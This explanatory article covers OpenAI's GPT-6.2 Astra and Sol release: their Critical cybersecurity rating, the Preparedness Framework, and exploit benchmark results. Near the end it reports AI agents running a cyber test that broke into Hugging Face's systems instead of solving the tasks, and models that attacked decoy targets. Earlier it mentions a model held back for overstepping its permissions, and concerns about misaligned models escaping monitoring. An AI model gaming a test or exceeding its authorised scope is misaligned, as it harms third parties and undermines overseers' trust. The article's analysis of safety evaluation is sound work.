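# Cybersecurity capabilities and access controls in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 release

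## What did OpenAI release in November 2026?

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are general-purpose AI models that OpenAI released for general sale on 17 November 2026. They write text and code, and they can also work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps when given a goal and access to a computer. Much of what makes a model useful to programmers also makes it useful to people who attack or defend computer systems. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy for rating dangerous capabilities and setting the safeguards that each rating requires.

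### How Astra and Sol differ

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI presents Astra as its frontier model for a user's "hardest projects" and Sol as an efficient, versatile model for everyday work.

Most of the evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra's strength at launch came from OpenAI, which cited benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional jobs with many steps, Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points while costing less than a third as much to run. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 5.5 points, at a twentieth of Fable's cost. OpenAI qualified the comparison with Fable by noting that Fable's leaderboard result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

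Sol performs closer to Astra than its lower price would suggest. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's figures, that Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, at about a fifth of the cost. On the LifeVal evaluation, Sol beat the older GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost.

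On Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.2 Astra was level with GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). These results don't show whether the models improved at security, because a model can get much better at finding flaws in software without getting better at everyday programming.

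The two models also differ in their risk rating for AI self-improvement, the Preparedness Framework's category for AI that could speed up AI research. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company with a High rating in this category, while Sol falls below that level. Both models are rated High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, so the cheaper model is not in a lower cyber risk class.

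### Availability and price

OpenAI released both models at the same time in ChatGPT Work (the part of ChatGPT for professional tasks), the coding tool Codex, and the API, which lets developers call a model from their own software. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans as eligible for access in ChatGPT Work and Codex. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, an administrator has to switch the models on. In the API, the models are named gpt-6.2-astra and gpt-6.2-sol, and each has an "Ultrafast" option.

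About a week later, on 24 November, Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that OpenAI was rolling out a version of Sol tuned for that tab, with gains in image understanding, instruction following and web research.

OpenAI charges for API use by the token, a chunk of text that averages a little less than a word in English. It charges separately for input and output, and gives a large discount on cached input, which is text the system processed in an earlier request and can reuse.

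| Price per million tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| Cached input | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Output | $40.00 | $10.00 |

Astra costs four times as much as Sol on every line of the price list. An agent working through a large body of code might read 2 million fresh tokens, reread 20 million cached ones and write 200,000. That would cost $32 with Astra ($16 for the fresh tokens, $8 for the cached ones and $8 for the output) and $8 with Sol.

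Sol costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. Astra's input and output prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and its cached input price is 60% lower. These discounts imply that GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output, so the job above would have cost $50.

These price cuts explain only part of OpenAI's figure of "less than a third of the cost" on Agents' Last Exam. Even if every token in the test had been cached input, the cuts would have lowered the cost only to 40% of what it was. The rest of the saving has to come from the model using fewer tokens to finish a task, as OpenAI says it does. A search for security flaws often takes many attempts, most of which find nothing, so a lower cost per attempt lets attackers and defenders make more attempts for the same money.

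### The names

OpenAI brought out several models with similar names in the second half of 2026, and it is easy to attach a result to the wrong one. The number in a name gives the generation and the word after it gives the line. These are the models that matter for cybersecurity:

| Date (2026) | Model | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | General model of the previous generation, rated High for cybersecurity |
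| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | General model, the first from OpenAI with a Critical rating |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Sol | General model for everyday work |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Security-trained version of GPT-6 Astra, for selected customers |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | General model for the hardest work |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | General model for everyday work |
| December | GPT-6.2 Cyber | Cyber model of the GPT-6.2 generation |

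"Sol" is the name most likely to mislead. The GPT-5.6 generation consisted of Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI launched its Sol model in July, according to The National (2026). When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI compared it throughout with GPT-5.6 Sol. Since then, Sol has been the name of the cheaper model below Astra. A September statement that "Astra" is safer or more capable than "Sol" therefore compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and does not apply to the two models released in November.

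OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. It had planned to do so in October but cancelled the release, Riley reports, after internal testing found that the model fell short on staying within the scope and permissions it was given. OpenAI announced the decision the day before DevDay, its developer event, where it launched only GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore directly succeeds GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6.2 Sol replaces a model that was less than two months old.

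The Cyber models are a separate product. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find vulnerabilities and confirm that they are exploitable, while keeping to the limits that researchers set. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, OpenAI first released it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. GPT-6 Cyber came out twelve days before GPT-6.2 Astra, so news reports often mention both. But GPT-6 Cyber is an older general model with extra security training, while GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer general model that anyone on an eligible plan can use, so test scores for one do not apply to the other.

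### Some terms from computer security

Suppose the software on a bank's web server, the computer that sends customers their account pages, contains a mistake. Under some rare condition, it skips the check on who is asking, and a stranger can read other people's statements. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or in a system's set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. It may exist for years without harming anybody.

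To take advantage of the vulnerability, someone needs an *exploit*, which is code or a procedure that makes the attack work. Here that would be a small program that deliberately triggers the rare condition and collects the statements. Developing an exploit can be harder than finding the flaw, because many flaws look serious but can't be reached in practice, or a second layer of protection stops the attack partway. AI models have struggled with this step too. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves.

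If the people who maintain the server software do not know about the flaw, it is a *zero-day*. They have had no days to work on a fix, so the bank has nothing to install, however careful it is. Once they learn of the flaw, they can write and release a correction, called a patch. The flaw is then no longer a zero-day, but the bank stays exposed until it installs the patch, and by that time word of the flaw has usually spread. Much ordinary security work aims to shorten the delay between a patch's release and its installation.

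The bank's own engineer and a thief might both ask the same capable model for an exploit. The engineer wants to prove to a sceptical manager that the flaw is real and that the server needs to go offline tonight, while the thief wants to steal the statements. Their requests can match word for word, and so can the code that comes back. Only the engineer has the bank's permission, but the request generally doesn't show who has it. Most security work, including this, is *dual-use*, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. Broadly, a company that sells such a model can either refuse the riskier requests from everyone, which also hinders legitimate work like the engineer's, or find out who is asking before it helps.

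### The system card and the launch statement

OpenAI publishes its ratings and most of its test results in a *system card*, the safety report released with a model. It described the GPT-5.6 card as a detailed report on its work to understand and reduce the models' risks before deployment. OpenAI posts the cards on a dedicated website, the Deployment Safety Hub.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on launch day and covers both models. It has chapters on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models, safeguards, and each of the three capabilities OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity chapter separates the evaluations that informed the Critical assessment from "additional informational assessments", so a result can appear in the card without counting towards the rating.

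A system card is a company's account of its own product, and outsiders cannot rerun the internal tests to check the results. Cards also change after publication. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) corrected its figures on a health benchmark nearly three weeks after release because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. On the same day, it added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The GPT-6.2 card also has a change log.

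Rojas reported that OpenAI, at launch, called GPT-6.2 Astra its most capable model so far in cybersecurity. The system card rates both Astra and Sol as Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, explains that a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating was not new in November, but OpenAI said it launched both GPT-6.2 models with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security help because their capabilities had increased. It acknowledged that these safeguards may also hinder some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing, and said it would work to bring the models to Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders.

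## What does the Critical rating mean, and why did both models get it?

A Critical rating means OpenAI believes a model could create a new kind of threat, one severe enough to kill thousands of people or do comparable economic damage. The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, runs most of the tests, and makes the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

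### How the framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its Tracked Categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible way for it to cause severe harm, OpenAI must be able to measure it, and the harm must reach the scale above. The harm must also be one that people could not cause with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

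Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical when it creates a new kind of risk "with no ready precedent". The 2023 version also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped, saying they played no part in how it ran the policy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the change as a move to two clear thresholds, each tied to specific commitments. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* grants that the lower levels may have done little by themselves, but defends them as part of a scale that helped people compare models. Losing that scale matters for GPT-6.2 because three quite different models now share the top rating.

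Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to draw out the capability. The group also considers how reliable the tests were and any other evidence it has, so a test score alone does not determine its conclusion.

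If the model is over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

For cybersecurity, the thresholds and their consequences are as follows:

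| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | With tools but "without human intervention", it can find zero-days "of all severity levels" and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or it can plan and carry out complete, novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
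| The danger OpenAI has in mind | Many more attacks of the kinds that already exist | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, using attacks that defenders cannot predict |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Safeguards that do the same for the greater risk |
| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside OpenAI | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk even if OpenAI plans no release; a halt until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard is |

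A misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. OpenAI requires protection against misaligned models in cybersecurity because a model that is good at breaking into systems might also break out of the restrictions and monitoring OpenAI places on it. The company would then lose its means of tracking every other risk.

OpenAI had not settled the last cell of the table when it published the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had no model at that level then, and wrote that it expected to update the framework again before it had one.

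### Two routes to Critical

The Critical definition for cybersecurity joins two conditions with an "or", so a model needs to meet only one of them.

The first requires working exploits for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. "All severity levels" presumably means that the model must be able to exploit the most serious flaws as well as minor ones. It must be able to do this against many real, important systems that are hardened, meaning that their makers have added layers of defence so that one mistake rarely gives an attacker control. The model must work without human intervention, though it may use tools such as a debugger, which inspects other software as it runs.

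The definition gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened", so two careful assessors with the same results could disagree about whether a model meets it.

The second condition is that the model, given an objective such as obtaining a certain set of records, can devise a new way to reach it and carry out the whole attack. The new element could be a zero-day, but OpenAI also mentions new methods of command and control, which is how an attacker sends orders to machines they have already taken over. A model could therefore meet this condition without finding an unknown software flaw. OpenAI considers new kinds of attack the most serious threat because they are rare and defenders cannot predict them.

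The High rating differs from Critical mainly in the kind of capability it covers. A model that let one criminal run a thousand ordinary attacks at once could do great damage and still be rated only High, because the attacks would be familiar and the targets only "reasonably" hardened.

### How OpenAI reached the top level in 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the cheapest. Sol and Terra fell short of Critical because they could not complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. OpenAI's tests suggested that the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI argued that this gave defenders a chance to repair their systems first, but warned that the chance might shrink as models got better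 at attacking.

Four weeks later, OpenAI had results from an unreleased model that put this head start in doubt. On 7 August it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice about the model, then called Astra and later GPT-6 Astra. The night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability.

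This was a weaker statement than a rating, but some coverage did not make the difference clear. Three days after the notice, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra after it "reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing". OpenAI did not announce that finding until 1 September.

In the meantime, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical. It paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and better protected its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

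A separate event had already slowed training. AI agents running a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The incident did not involve Astra, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It then continued with smaller-scale work but kept certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

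OpenAI therefore delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it did not stop all work on the model. Whether this satisfied the 2025 framework depends on how one reads its halt clause. Read literally, the clause applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI made that finding only after it had tightened its controls. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the framework calls for extra safeguards during development and does not mention a halt. On this reading, OpenAI followed its policy, but the duty to halt depends on when OpenAI itself makes the finding, which weakens the clause as a constraint.

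*Path to Astra* contains something like the missing Critical standard. It says OpenAI's safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from using the model to do the things in the threshold definition, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without permission. The second requirement applies inside the company as well as after release. These are goals, and the post sets no pass mark for them. Neither this post nor the August notice mentions a new version of the framework.

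### The first Critical rating

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also run automated benchmarks, but the evidence most relevant to the definition came from tests on real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes giving the model the source code of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, along with common research tools and a goal. OpenAI's security experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but the rules barred them from offering ideas or steering the work. The model found previously unknown flaws in both targets and built working exploits.

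The rule against expert help addresses the "without human intervention" part of the definition well. The evidence on hardening is a little less clear. After the model first exploited the browser, the experts found that the build lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI then had the model adapt its exploit to the official release, and it succeeded. That makes two well-defended targets in the expert-led tests, which OpenAI evidently counted together with its other results as evidence for the "many" in the definition.

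OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions the model met. Its plain-language summary, about finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, matches the first but is slightly looser than the definition. The summary leaves out "all severity levels" and rules out only a person guiding each step, so the model might still need some human help.

### The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

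By November, OpenAI already had a model that met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the GPT-6.2 models were its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the new system card, quotes OpenAI's determination that both models also meet the threshold.

OpenAI's determination gives both models a Critical rating but, as with GPT-6 Astra, does not specify which condition they met. OpenAI presents the rating as the outcome of the assessments in the card. According to the card's safety overview, OpenAI's evaluations showed that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were the most capable models it had released for cybersecurity tasks. This largely explains the rating, because GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold eleven weeks earlier and any model at least as capable would meet it too.

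This reasoning applies to Sol only if the statement is true of each model separately. OpenAI describes the two models together and does not rank them. Sol could be much less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra and still meet the Critical threshold, because the framework has no level above Critical and no gradations within it.

Sol and Astra can both be rated Critical for cybersecurity while only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement, because OpenAI rates each category separately and the two thresholds concern different kinds of work. A model is High for self-improvement if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Such an assistant would run experiments, find errors in training code and improve other models. A model can fall short of that and still find and exploit a flaw in a browser.

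Price also doesn't affect the rating, because the definition of Critical depends on what a model can do. OpenAI had given a whole family the same cyber rating before, when it rated the cheap GPT-5.6 Luna High alongside the flagship Sol.

### How much weight the rating can bear

The Critical rating describes the model's capability before safeguards, not how dangerous the released product is. In its threshold tests, OpenAI tries to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it uses the highest settings, the best supporting software available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Ordinary customers get a model that refuses many cyber requests, with filters and monitoring around it. However, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on capability, because people keep finding better ways to draw capability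 out of a model after release.

Under the 2023 version of the framework, the public would also have seen a score for the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI allowed itself to release only models that scored "medium" or below on that measure, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Releasing a model that still scored "critical" after safeguards would therefore have breached the policy. The current version lets OpenAI release a model rated Critical if it finds the safeguards sufficient.

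That finding is a separate judgement, and the one that matters most to the public. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should weigh the model's capability, the harms it could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other developers' models already pose. The framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. OpenAI did not invoke this provision in its August and September announcements about GPT-6 Astra.

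The definition of severe harm limits the finding further. OpenAI concludes that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A theft from one bank or a week of disruption at one hospital would be far below that threshold. OpenAI says its protections address lesser harms too, but the finding that allows a release under the framework gives little assurance about them.

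OpenAI could have reasons to rate its own models too low or too high. A Critical rating brings delays, extra security costs and complaints from customers whose legitimate requests the model refuses. It is also publicity for a very powerful product. The first rating delayed parts of a flagship model's development and release by several weeks, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI gave it for publicity alone. The ratings in November were less of a burden because most of what a Critical model requires was already in place.

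Outside evidence mostly supports the rating. The clearest support comes from AISI, the UK government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes running both models, with cyber safeguards disabled, against a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in unaided, which comes close to the second condition for Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI's safety work, commented only that the models' record cyber capability was "to be expected".

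The strongest contrary evidence concerns the September rating. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, which tested the model in cooperation with OpenAI, found a sharp rise in capability and several real zero-days, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both routes to Critical require hardened targets. Irregular did not say that OpenAI had rated the model wrongly, and OpenAI's own browser test did end in a successful attack on an official release. Both results can be right if "hardened" covers a range of targets and GPT-6 Astra could defeat only some of them. In that case the September rating was defensible but close to the line, and AISI's later result makes it look better supported.

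AISI's work does not directly support the Critical rating of GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI released in November, because the Sol model that AISI tested was GPT-5.6 Sol.

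## How did the models do on OpenAI's own cyber tests?

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 22 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench Internal Port, a test in which a model has to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws. Rojas took the figure from OpenAI's launch announcement. Neither Rojas's report nor Newsroom America's includes any other cyber score for GPT-6.2 Astra, or any score for GPT-6.2 Sol. For now, the evidence for Sol's cyber ability is OpenAI's general statement that the two models are its most capable in this field.

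A gain of 22 points is hard to interpret without the starting score, the size of the test and the test conditions. In September, OpenAI published much of this information for GPT-6 Astra, which it evaluated on the same test and several others, so most of the available numbers are for that older model.

### What the models had to do

ExploitBench measures whether a model can develop working exploits for known vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Penligent, a security vendor that collected OpenAI's figures, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.5%.

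ExploitBench Internal Port is OpenAI's private version of the same test. It contains 20 high-severity flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, all disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports how often a model achieves arbitrary code execution, meaning an attacker could run any instructions they liked. GPT-6 Astra managed this 39.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the September release.

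ExploitGym also requires models to produce working exploits. Researchers at UC Berkeley created it with OpenAI and other AI developers, but OpenAI produces the scores it announces. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its machine-readable form, without the source code its programmers wrote. People who analyse malicious software do this routinely, as do people looking for flaws in commercial products. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

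In June, OpenAI reported results on two further benchmarks for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security-trained model. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The general GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8%, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber*.

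The table lists the main scores. A dash means no published score was found. GPT-6.2 Sol has no column because every entry would be a dash.

| Test | Models before GPT-6 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% | 100% | – | – |
| ExploitBench Internal Port | GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5% | 39.0% | – | 22 points above GPT-6 Astra; about 61% if the test did not change |
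| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5 25.95%; GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% | 42.4% | 48.5% | – |
| SRE-Bench, first attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol 55.9% | 88.0% | – | – |
| SRE-Bench, within four attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7% | 99.2% | – | – |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5 81.8%; GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6% | – | – | – |

The 61% is inferred by adding 22 points to 39.0%. It holds only if OpenAI used the same 20 flaws in November and did not remeasure GPT-6 Astra. The second condition may not hold, because OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it gave at launch.

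### Which results bear on the Critical rating

The 22-point gain comes from the launch announcement, and it is unclear whether the evaluation behind it informed the Critical assessment or is one that the GPT-6.2 system card lists as informational. *Path to Astra* did not make this distinction for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI described a mix of public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert-led assessments, and based its conclusion on all of them together.

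They are not equally relevant, though. ExploitBench starts from a known flaw, so it doesn't test the search for unknown flaws or the complete attack that the two routes to Critical require. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than three quarters of the benchmark and still fell short of Critical. Even a perfect score would not have shown whether GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

The expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system come much closer to the definition. In the browser test, GPT-6 Astra's exploit escaped the sandbox, the walled-off area meant to contain a malicious web page, and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating-system test, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine. These two demonstrations show that the model can do such things, but not how often it would succeed.

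The most striking numbers for GPT-6 Cyber are OpenAI's counts, as reported by Radar Digital, of 81 severe flaws identified in Firefox and 948 exploits developed on Linux. Neither count comes with the number of attempts or the cost, and the 948 exploits may involve fewer than 948 flaws, because one flaw can support many exploits. The counts are good evidence that the model is useful on real software, but they can't be compared directly with the percentages.

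### Safeguards, attempts and time

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that its GPT-6 Astra results reflect access through Daybreak Blue, the tier that gives approved defenders general models with fewer cyber restrictions. According to noze, the expert-led tests ran without production safeguards. An ordinary customer would get much less help. *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity*, a review by the security vendor MindFort, found that the public model refuses advanced offensive work, including writing demonstration exploits. Running ExploitBench through a normal account would therefore mostly measure refusals.

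The number of attempts matters as much as the safeguards, and for the internal port we can partly infer it from the scores. With 20 flaws and one attempt at each, every score would be a multiple of 5%, so scores of 39.0% and 11.5% imply repeated attempts. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, and each flaw gets the same number of attempts, the smallest number that produces both scores is ten per flaw, with 78 successes out of 200 for GPT-6 Astra and 23 out of 200 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So 39.0% is probably the chance of success on a single try, averaged over the flaws. An attacker who can try again would do better, but how much better depends on whether the failures are due to bad luck or lack of ability.

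SRE-Bench gives a hint, because noze reports scores for both one and four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 44.1% of the tasks on the first attempt, and extra attempts recovered 12.8 points of that, or 29%. GPT-6 Astra failed 12.0% and recovered 11.2 points, or 93%. This pattern may not carry over from reverse engineering to writing exploits, which is a different job, but if it does, single-attempt scores understate the gap between the two models.

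MindFort reports that OpenAI also removed ExploitBench's six-hour limit for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning that both finish fast enough that the limit barely matters. That is plausible for GPT-6 Astra, which solves every task, but less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose hardest tasks are the most likely to run long. Scores from before the change come from a slightly different test.

### Saturation, and why OpenAI built a fresh test

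A benchmark is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes that model's ExploitBench result as saturated, so the test can no longer show improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra could be slightly better than GPT-6 Astra at exploiting known flaws or ten times better, and both would score 100%. A saturated test is still useful only for detecting problems. If a later model scored 80%, something would have gone wrong, perhaps in the test set-up or because the model had started refusing.

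Scores on cyber tests have been rising quickly toward the maximum. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A test that separates models well may therefore be of little use six months later. Scores can still rise on ExploitGym and on the outside suite that Irregular ran, where GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges.

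OpenAI said it built the internal port for a different reason, to limit contamination. Once a flaw is public, people publish the fix, analyse the mistake and often post a working exploit, all of which can end up in a later model's training data. The model might then pass a test by reproducing an answer from that data. Flaws disclosed from June 2026 onwards were less likely to be in GPT-6 Astra's training data.

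GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the old flaws in ExploitBench and 39.0% on the new ones in the port, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 11.5%. Memorisation could explain some of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder, and the scoring may be stricter, since the port's figure counts only the most complete kind of success. The port clearly shows a wider gap between the models than the saturated ExploitBench did. GPT-6 Astra's score was about 1.3 times GPT-5.6 Sol's on ExploitBench and 3.4 times on the port.

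During this test, GPT-6 Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. The test was about known flaws, and the discovery of new ones is arguably better evidence for the Critical rating than the score.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the November gain. The first is that the test had only twenty flaws, so a gain of 22 points amounts to between four and five more flaws. In the worst case, where a model either always or never solves a given flaw, the standard error on GPT-6 Astra's 39.0% is about 11 points, so a different batch of twenty similar flaws could easily have given it 30% or 50%. The comparison between the two models is more reliable if both faced the same flaws, because an easy batch would have helped both.

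The other is that a test built from new flaws becomes less reliable as people write about them. Flaws disclosed between June and August were new to a model released at the start of September, but by 17 November people had had up to five months to write about them. If GPT-6.2 Astra's training data runs later than GPT-6 Astra's, some of the 22 points could come from the contamination the port was meant to avoid. A port built from flaws disclosed in October or November would address this, and OpenAI could build one cheaply.

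### Why scores from different announcements may not compare

In June OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. It later reported 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer general model. Even GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, scored less than three points above GPT-5.5-Cyber. These scores don't fit with anything else OpenAI or outside testers found, because in date order they would mean that OpenAI's cyber models got worse over the summer and then barely recovered.

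Part of the explanation is that GPT-5.5-Cyber is a specialised model. In June, it scored 39.5%, about 13.5 points above plain GPT-5.5's 25.95%. In the GPT-6 generation, GPT-6 Cyber scored 6.1 points above GPT-6 Astra. Some of each gap may reflect willingness rather than skill, since a general model that declines a task scores the same as one that tries and fails. It is fairer to compare general models with each other and security-trained models with each other. Scores rose in both groups, from 25.95% to 30.3% to 42.4% for the general models and from 39.5% to 48.5% for the security-trained ones.

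Even those sequences are comparable only if the test conditions stayed the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it reported that the ExploitGym scores of all three models in the family improved strongly as it increased their reasoning, the amount of thinking a model does before and between actions. The same model can have several legitimate ExploitGym scores, so a news report that gives one without the reasoning setting is incomplete. Comparisons with other companies' models have the same problem. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens, a claim about efficiency as much as skill.

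Cheating is another source of error. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running ExploitGym, and they did it instead of solving the test's tasks. In a later version of the test with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol often went after the decoys and GPT-6 Astra did not. The score is inaccurate whether or not the cheating works, because an agent that succeeds gets credit for tasks it didn't solve and one that fails wastes its budget.

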